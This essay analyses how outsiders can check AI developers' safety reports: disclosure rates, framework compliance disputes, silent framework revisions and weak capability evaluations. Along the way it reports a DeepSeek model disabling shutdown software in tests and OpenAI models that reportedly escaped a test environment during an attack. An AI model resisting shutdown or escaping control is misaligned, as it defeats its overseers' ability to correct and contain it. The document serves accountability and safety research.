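In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, applied this kind of check to 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which carries the Reuters account, reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result it could match to the model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 31 had results published by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that did not meet the definition.

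SemiAnalysis's definition required a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model and excluded general statements that a company had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it. DeepSeek, for example, describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks in a public document about its methods, but such a description does not count unless it includes a result for a particular release. The result could concern almost any safety topic. A score for toxic language or privacy counted as much as a test for help with biological weapons, so readers may learn little about severe risks even from the 31 successes.

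The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as a release. The 857 models consist of 741 product models and 116 research models, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), and SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score one out of eight, or 12.5%, even though the tests cover the version that is probably the most dangerous. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages because the companies name and divide their versions differently.

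It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous capability tests that covered cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how many small variants a company releases, and it concerns the models that matter most. It also fits with the Future of Life Institute's review, which could not find a published safety framework at three of the same companies.

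SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% cannot show how far China lags behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models and would surely do better on those. But a fair comparison would also have to include their minor releases since 2021 under the same matching rule. A smaller variant would count as a miss if its developer had published results only for the main model of the family, so the American figure might be several times higher and still be low.

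The count also doesn't measure how much testing takes place. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies may have run tests privately, and some results don't include a company's name. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute has found high risks in its tests of Chinese models but anonymised most of the results. An anonymous result may help a regulator or the company itself, but someone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe can't use it.

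### Punctual reports can still be wrong

A company that fails this check has at least made its safety claims impossible to examine for a while. Passing shows much less, because the check doesn't cover how well the company tested its model. The technical report on Gemini 2.5 covers the expected areas of severe risk and states a clear conclusion, so it would pass on everything except its date. The result would be the same if Google's testers had prompted the model badly and seen only part of what it could do.

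Length is a poor guide too. Fortune reported that the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card was six pages long, while TIME reported eight, and a company could double the length of such a card by adding benchmark tables. If critics mostly complain about missing and short documents, a company's easiest response is to publish a long one on the day of release. That would be better than publishing nothing, since better-qualified readers would have something to work on, but the company could do it without changing its tests.

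The release date is also an odd deadline for reporting some dangers. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public can, and a model that can hack or evade control could cause harm during that time. A card published on the release date would come too late to warn anyone of that harm.

A check of dates and headings can miss important omissions, as tests of a DeepSeek model in October 2026 illustrate. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public interface, without funding or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun published both figures and cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise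 that it was being tested. A developer that published only the 2% figure, on launch day and under the right heading, would pass the check in this section but badly mislead its readers.

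## Checking releases and revisions against the developer's own framework

Once a report has appeared on time, readers can make the harder check of whether the developer did what its own safety framework requires. A reader finds a clause in the framework that imposes a duty under some condition, looks in the system card for a fact that meets the condition, and looks for evidence that the developer carried out the duty. This takes patience more than technical skill. Because the developer wrote the rule and reported the fact, the reader doesn't need a theory of how dangerous the model is. The check tests compliance in Homewood and colleagues' sense, and a developer with a poor framework can pass it.

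In August 2025 xAI published a framework with a rule that was unusually easy for outsiders to check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that logs framework changes, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. She argues that loss of control is if anything a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. Anyone could find the discrepancy by comparing two numbers, but whether xAI had broken its rule depended on which models the rule covered.

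### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks with software tools, on 5 February 2026. The first page of the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this the "first launch we are treating as High capability" in cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

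OpenAI relied on three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on vulnerable web applications, and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass the thresholds on all three. It improved most clearly on the simulated networks, where it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI didn't think these results proved that the model had High capability, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

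According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, the rating requires tighter security, barriers to misuse by customers, help for other organisations' defenders, and "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". The dispute is about the last requirement. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or hiding what it can do. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI's framework also bars the company from releasing a High model before it has put safeguards in place.

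Nearly all the safeguards OpenAI describes in the card are meant to stop outsiders from misusing the model, though the introduction suggests compliance by saying that the High rating is "activating the associated safeguards". For example, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it requires people who often use the riskier hacking functions to verify their identity. The card discusses misalignment in internal use only near the end. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, and it concedes that this monitoring "does not protect against harm" well enough to satisfy its own standard for internal deployment.

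In a note explaining why it went ahead, OpenAI says it had "recently realized" that the framework's "ambiguous" wording could suggest that every internally deployed model with a High cyber rating needed these safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to steal a copy of itself or sabotage research.

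The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on "proxy evaluations", or stand-in tests, and that its own experts had confirmed this.

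The critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also made two arguments that don't depend on the wording. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

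OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable as policy. A model that hacks well but loses track of its work after an hour has little chance of secretly sabotaging research, so safeguards against sabotage could perhaps wait until it can also sustain longer tasks. OpenAI itself disclosed the ambiguity and the weakness of its monitoring, and the critics would have had a much weaker case without those disclosures.

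OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It couldn't prove that the model had either High hacking ability or long-range autonomy. It applied the High rating for hacking anyway because it couldn't rule that ability out, but it treated the lack of proof of autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test or threshold for this kind of autonomy. It names one proxy, TerminalBench, but gives no score.

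Other results in the card are mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular ran. These results neither show that the model had long-range autonomy nor rule it out. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would probably have required the safeguards even under its own interpretation of the clause.

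### What the documents could settle

Outsiders could establish more than usual about this case because OpenAI had published most of the damaging facts. The remaining disagreements depend on records it has not published.

| Point | What OpenAI's published account establishes | What only internal evidence could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity | Whether the model truly had that capability |
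| Internal use | OpenAI deployed the model internally and monitored it | Whether the deployment was "large-scale" |
| Safeguards | The monitoring fell short of OpenAI's standard for internal risks | Whether OpenAI had other protections that it didn't describe |
| Wording | OpenAI accepts that readers could take the clause to require safeguards | What the drafters meant, and when OpenAI noticed the ambiguity |
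| Autonomy | OpenAI had no robust test | The proxy results and the experts' reasons |

The date when OpenAI noticed the ambiguity could matter a good deal. If its staff had always read the clause narrowly, the company made a drafting mistake and admitted it. If they first thought of the narrow reading while preparing a release that would otherwise have had to wait, that reading looks much more like an excuse. Outsiders could tell which happened from old drafts and emails, but not from a system card.

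A dispute with Google stalled much earlier because the company disclosed less. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had conducted further safety evaluations.

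A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. Her suspicion is reasonable, but users cannot see which model produces an answer. The clause she quotes commits Google to carry out evaluations but not to publish them, so the lack of published results doesn't establish a violation.

### What followed the complaint

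In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. The office does not seem to have announced any finding on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint since. OpenAI had promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. Zhu, who was still working on the collection of framework versions in September 2026, found no OpenAI version numbered later than the one that applied in February.

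OpenAI's defence became less useful after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which two of its models escaped their test environment and reportedly operated independently for days. One was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was unreleased, so the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But OpenAI could no longer plausibly say its latest models lacked it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked Nolan where the safeguards were now.

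The attack also started an argument about a second clause. OpenAI promises in the framework to halt development of a model that reaches Critical, the higher danger level, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Johnston thought the attacking models were at that level on a plain reading. But he pointed out that the definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack would qualify. When Nolan asked whether the models had reached Critical, OpenAI didn't answer and promised a technical report instead.

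Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

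The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. No court has yet tested the allegations. Even if the state wins, that may not settle how to read the clause the Midas Project complained about.

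The suit also suggests that internal evidence can be hard to get. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state is right, an office with legal power to demand records had obtained little more by November than the public could read.

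### When the framework changes

Revising a framework can hide an earlier violation. If OpenAI writes its narrow reading into the next version, a reader who compares the February release with that version will see nothing wrong. In June 2026, xAI removed the honesty threshold that made Grok Code Fast 1 so easy to check. It substituted a general statement about judging whether each risk is acceptable, and it published no account of the revision.

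Zhu's *Silent Revision* shows how often readers would miss such changes. Zhu compared the commitments in twelve pairs of successive versions from the collection, which came from seven companies. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu counted new commitments as well as changes to old ones.

A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what the company must do after a given result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

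Meta, for example, announced in its changelog that its response to a high risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new commitment is weaker, but Meta disclosed the change clearly. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months, but told readers only that it was adjusting "the update cadence". Zhu classes this as partly announced. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Its account of the changes doesn't mention this, so the change is silent.

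Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of some kind. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. Zhu calculates two rates from these figures:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 ≈ 64%
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

The strict rate is more relevant to someone who relies on the company's account to learn what changed, and the lenient rate to someone who only needs to know where to look and will compare the texts there. Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text, because a single unannounced edit counts three times if it affects three commitments. When Zhu instead counted affected sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

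The rates also leave out xAI's four revisions, which xAI published without any account of the changes. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%. Zhu also left out five revisions for which Anthropic published a copy with every edit marked.

Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, or 75%. Companies also added 173 new commitments. With those included, those 230 changes make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Counting changes can't show whether the new commitments make up for the losses.

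Companies were also less open about weakenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. Companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but they were less likely to make clear that a change weakened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

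The evidence for this contrast is weaker than Zhu's p-value of 0.022 suggests, because the test treats the changes as independent, although many of them come from the same revision and changelog. Zhu acknowledges this problem when comparing different types of account, but uses the simpler test here. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, which would happen about 3.5% of the time if each direction were equally likely. But some pairs contain very few strengthenings, and OpenAI's has only two.

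A small edit significantly changed one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds, which concerns models that speed up AI development. The threshold originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In the next version, the model must already have been used this way, and the acceleration is measured against "historical rates". Google told readers that it had sharpened its definitions.

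Zhu emphasises the loss of the numbers, which gave outsiders something to measure against, but the loss of "can" may matter more. Google could have found in a test that a new model crossed the old threshold, whereas a model crosses the new one only after it has accelerated AI progress, which may be too late for a safeguard that should be in place beforehand.

The study's main limitation is that Zhu was the only human coder and relied on Claude models for every check. Zhu also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the result. The repeated runs lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. They lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, because most of the revised judgements moved changes from silent to partly announced, and the strict measure counts both.

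The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a vague notice counts as a full announcement. The two other Claude models that coded a sample produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, against 58% in Zhu's coding of the same entries. So it seems fairly safe to conclude that the companies' accounts leave at least half of material changes unclear. The number they leave out completely is much less certain, and a second human coder would help more than further runs of Claude.

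### Redlines and changelogs

The most useful aid to outside checking is a redline, a marked-up copy like those Anthropic published for those five revisions. Zhu traced one of the revisions and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marks all five, but by the strict measure, the changelog and version history alone would have left two undisclosed. Readers still have to do some interpretation, because six of the redline's 15 marked passages are only editorial, and Anthropic never states whether two of the five material changes made the commitment stronger or weaker.

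Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, the February 2026 rewrite. It explained the rewrite in more than 14,000 words, including a long justification for giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally. But 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict measure, and 27 by the lenient one. A long explanation can help readers judge the reasons for a major change and still include little about dozens of smaller ones.

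Short changelogs have the same problem if they describe only broad themes. Microsoft's lists six items for 21 material changes, and 86% of the changes were silent by the strict measure. Across the eight pairs, the number of items in an account predicted openness better than its length did, though the sample is too small to establish this firmly.

Anyone with both versions of a framework can produce a redline in minutes with ordinary software, even if the developer does not publish one. Identifying which edits change an obligation is harder. The developer's staff are better placed to do this because they know which changes they intended.

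SB 53 doesn't require companies to list the individual changes to their frameworks. After a material change, a company must publish the revised framework and a justification within thirty days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy this with broad descriptions. Zhu proposes that both require a list of every material change and its direction. The strict silent rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those after. The sample is too small to judge the law's effect, but it provides no evidence that the duty to justify revisions has made individual changes easier to find.

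A list of changes is also of little use if the company removes the older text. Gallagher says Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, specifically to satisfy SB 53. It contains fewer firm commitments than Anthropic's main framework. Its itemised changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. Unless someone saved them, readers cannot check whether the changelog is complete.

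## Checking whether reported tests support the safety conclusion

A developer can publish its report on time, obey its own framework and still draw a conclusion that its tests don't support. Finding this kind of fault takes more expertise than comparing dates or clauses. A reader has to decide, for instance, whether a 59% score on a set of virology questions is good evidence that a model can't help anyone make a dangerous virus.

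### From a test score to a release decision

Until about May 2025, the leading developers argued that their models were safe to release because they lacked dangerous abilities. For biological weapons, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon would score at least T on a certain test.
2. Testers who tried hard to bring out the model's full ability got a score below T.
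3. The model therefore can't give that help, and the developer can release it without special safeguards.

The first premise is plausible only if the test is easier than the real task. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Real laboratory work is harder than multiple choice, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of that skill, so the developer would need further tests.

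Easy tests stop being useful once models pass them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological tests. They found that models had overtaken human experts on most of the publicly described benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring. They consider a low score on such a benchmark reassuring, but a high score "highly ambiguous".

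The second premise depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. They can give it tools, improve their prompts, let it try repeatedly or undo its training to refuse. If they skip steps that real users would take, the score will be too low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ways that tests can fall short of later use, including less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that most AI risk evaluations are biased toward underestimating the worst case.

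McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, turned these requirements into a reporting standard called STREAM. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and most of them serve one of these purposes:

| What a reader has to judge | What the developer needs to report |
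|---|---|
| Whether the test resembles a necessary part of the danger | The threat in question, the number and type of test items, and a sample item |
| Whether users could get more out of the model | The exact version, any active safeguards, and the tools, prompts and attempts allowed |
| Whether the score is high or low | How human experts or novices did, and how their test differed from the model's |
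| What the score implies | The scores that would indicate or rule out the ability, and whether the developer chose them beforehand |
| Whether the developer could have reached a different conclusion | The results that would have led it to rate the risk higher |

The last row is probably the most important for an outsider. If a developer never states which results would have changed its decision, a reader can't tell whether the tests affected that decision.

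### Stein-Perlman's critique

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why their test results meant their models were safe, even though the results often seemed to show strong performance. He also thought that all three elicited their models' abilities poorly and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how poorly.

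Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did "not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman thought its report on hacking was better because the scores were low enough to suggest safety, though Google still didn't say what score it would have found concerning.

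Anthropic published more thresholds than the others. Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd, including one from an experiment in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model's help. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic associated significant additional risk with a fivefold improvement, although people without the model already scored about 25%. If the maximum score is 100%, the largest possible improvement is about fourfold.

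Anthropic had used the same figure for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with a second, lower limit. It considered the risk acceptable if the improvement was no more than 2.8 times. One group of participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, an improvement of about 2.1 times. The group could have exceeded the lower limit by averaging more than about 67% with the model, so that limit could have led to a different conclusion, even if the upper one couldn't.

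### OpenAI's biology tests of o3

Stein-Perlman's most detailed biology example is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI decided that o3 fell short of its High level, which for biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It also wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of that level. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes four tests:

| Test | Human scores | Result for o3 |
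|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat | None in OpenAI's discussion | Above 20% at every stage without refusal training; OpenAI thought the test was "reaching saturation" |
| 350 questions about problems in virology experiments | 40% on average | Above the human average |
| 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below the consensus; above the median only with web browsing and without refusal training |
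| Questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

No version of o3 reached the experts' consensus score on the last two tests, and most versions did worse than the median expert on laboratory protocols. Stein-Perlman's claim that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the last three tests is therefore too strong. OpenAI could have used these scores to argue that o3 still lacked a skill a novice would need from it.

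But OpenAI didn't make that argument, and Stein-Perlman's main objection stands. OpenAI never explained why four mixed results put o3 "on the cusp" but not over the threshold, or which scores would have put it over. A novice might also get plenty of help from a model that is somewhat worse than a consensus of experts. And OpenAI warned in the same card that its results "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and a lower bound can't by itself show that an ability is below a threshold.

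The virology result was also harder to interpret than it looked. OpenAI asked for one correct answer to each question, and on this version o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer, though it published this recommendation after the o3 card came out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that when SecureBio used the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version had probably become too easy to show the improvement. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists average only 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, even with internet access.

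OpenAI's case on hacking was stronger, though it also lacked a stated threshold. OpenAI wrote that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles but didn't say what would have been sufficient. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 59% of them. However, it failed to break into a simulated company network unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, found that o3 solved none of its four hardest challenges and concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. This outside result makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible even without a threshold, but Stein-Perlman didn't discuss it.

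### How hard Anthropic tried with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Outsiders can rarely check elicitation, because they see only the score the developer obtained. Stein-Perlman found an exception in Anthropic's tests of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could speed up AI research. Anthropic used four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. On the RE-Bench scale, 0 is the score of the starting solution given to the model and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution.

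Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had earlier tested the predecessor on the same tasks, and Stein-Perlman gives that score as 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. If METR scored higher because it was better at eliciting the older model's abilities, Anthropic's score for the new model was a poor measure of what it could do.

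Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it hoped to reduce in a future release. It didn't mention METR's number or explain the differences. Stein-Perlman thought the real reason was probably worse elicitation. But in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he admitted that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

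The number of attempts can greatly change a score. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* says that most of the models' solutions on RE-Bench scored close to 0, but a few were very good. A tester who took the best of several runs would therefore get a much higher average than one who counted single runs, even if both used equally good prompts and tools. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind raised a score on its own AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting multiple attempts.

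He thinks multiple attempts are the better measure, since users can often try again and keep the best result. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, for much the same reason. The argument is convincing for tasks where a user can easily recognise a good answer, such as making a program run faster, but less so where checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it.

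Besides RE-Bench, Anthropic based its conclusion on a set of 42 difficult programming problems. It wanted to rule out that the model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it had set a threshold of 50% on the set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23%. Its score would have stayed below the threshold with modestly better elicitation, though perhaps not with ten attempts at each problem.

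Another test was much closer. Anthropic had set a threshold of 20% for successful runs on a data-cleaning task, and the model succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic acknowledged was close to the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time, so 30 runs were too few to show that this model's true success rate was below 20%. Readers can do this calculation only because Anthropic published both the threshold and the number of runs.

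### Replies and later cards

The discussion under *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* contains no identifiable reply from any of the three companies. One commenter defended very high thresholds, arguing that models do better on short tests than in real work because the tests don't require long-term memory or continued learning. Another claimed to have used Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws, which would support the complaint about elicitation. In his earlier post, Stein-Perlman said a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about counting only one attempt on programming problems, but he couldn't reproduce that person's argument.

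The companies soon changed the disputed conclusion about biology, at least for their newest models. Anthropic had already applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't clearly rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July, and the *GPT-5* system card records the same decision for GPT-5's main reasoning model in August. That summer, Google DeepMind and xAI also acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. These decisions don't prove that o3 had such abilities, since the later models were more capable.

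After this change, developers had to show that their safeguards worked, rather than explain why high biology scores were harmless. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters could stop misuse by customers. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its filters. xAI announced "filters" without explaining them, and its model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow.

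He was less satisfied with the companies' claims that criminals couldn't steal their models. Anthropic, for example, claimed protection against organised criminals but excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the model. The company added this exclusion shortly before the security standard took effect. An outsider who takes over such an insider's account could have the same access, so the exclusion may cover many of the attackers the standard is supposed to stop.

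The hacking reports improved in one respect. By February 2026 OpenAI was measuring GPT-5.3-Codex against thresholds on three named tests. Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have dropped RE-Bench. The contents list of its February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes the difficult programming problems and an internal research suite but has no heading for RE-Bench. Dropping a test is reasonable when better ones exist, but Anthropic seems not to have explained why METR's score was more than twice as high.

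### The comparison with the STREAM standard

Stein-Perlman said he had picked his examples of bad elicitation selectively. Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, made a more systematic check in October 2025, using OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports that any company had published by that spring, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it is.

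Reed and colleagues compared every chemical or biological benchmark in the reports with the standard, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers worked independently and all three then settled disagreements, but only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers sent their drafts to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the judgements.

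Of the 23 criteria in the combined results, 16 were met at least partially, and eight fully, by at least one report for some benchmark. Results for individual benchmarks were much worse. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially for its laboratory protocol questions, but only 8 of 22 for its long written questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These counts weight every criterion equally, so they are only a rough guide to how much a reader could learn.

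All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have overturned the company's conclusion. Without the last two, readers can't check the second premise of the safety argument or tell what would have counted against it. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no samples, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions required recall of facts or difficult planning.

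Other omissions would have been easy to fix. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology score but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the human experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the added scores make Google's reassuring conclusion look much less obvious than it did in Google's own chart.

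The study covers only benchmarks, which Ho and Berg estimate made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It leaves out experiments with human participants and open-ended testing by experts, which were more important to some of the conclusions. STREAM also measures only how well a company reports its tests. A company could satisfy every criterion with a terrible test, as long as it disclosed enough for readers to see that the test was terrible.

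Reed and colleagues asked for repeats of their study on newer models, but none seems to have appeared in 2026. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, though Ho and Berg found OpenAI's biology section on o3 substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. Later papers still complain about missing detail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) does so in general terms. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) applies the complaint to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that outsiders still couldn't reproduce the evidence for its safety despite a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. This is a position paper with selected examples, so it can't show whether the average card has improved since 2025.

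### Tests of what a model tends to do

Besides testing what a model can do, developers run alignment assessments, which test whether it tends to deceive people, sabotage work or otherwise act against the developers' intentions. In 2025 Stein-Perlman left these assessments out of his critique because Anthropic had said its safety case didn't depend on them. Alignment assessments become more important when developers can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm.

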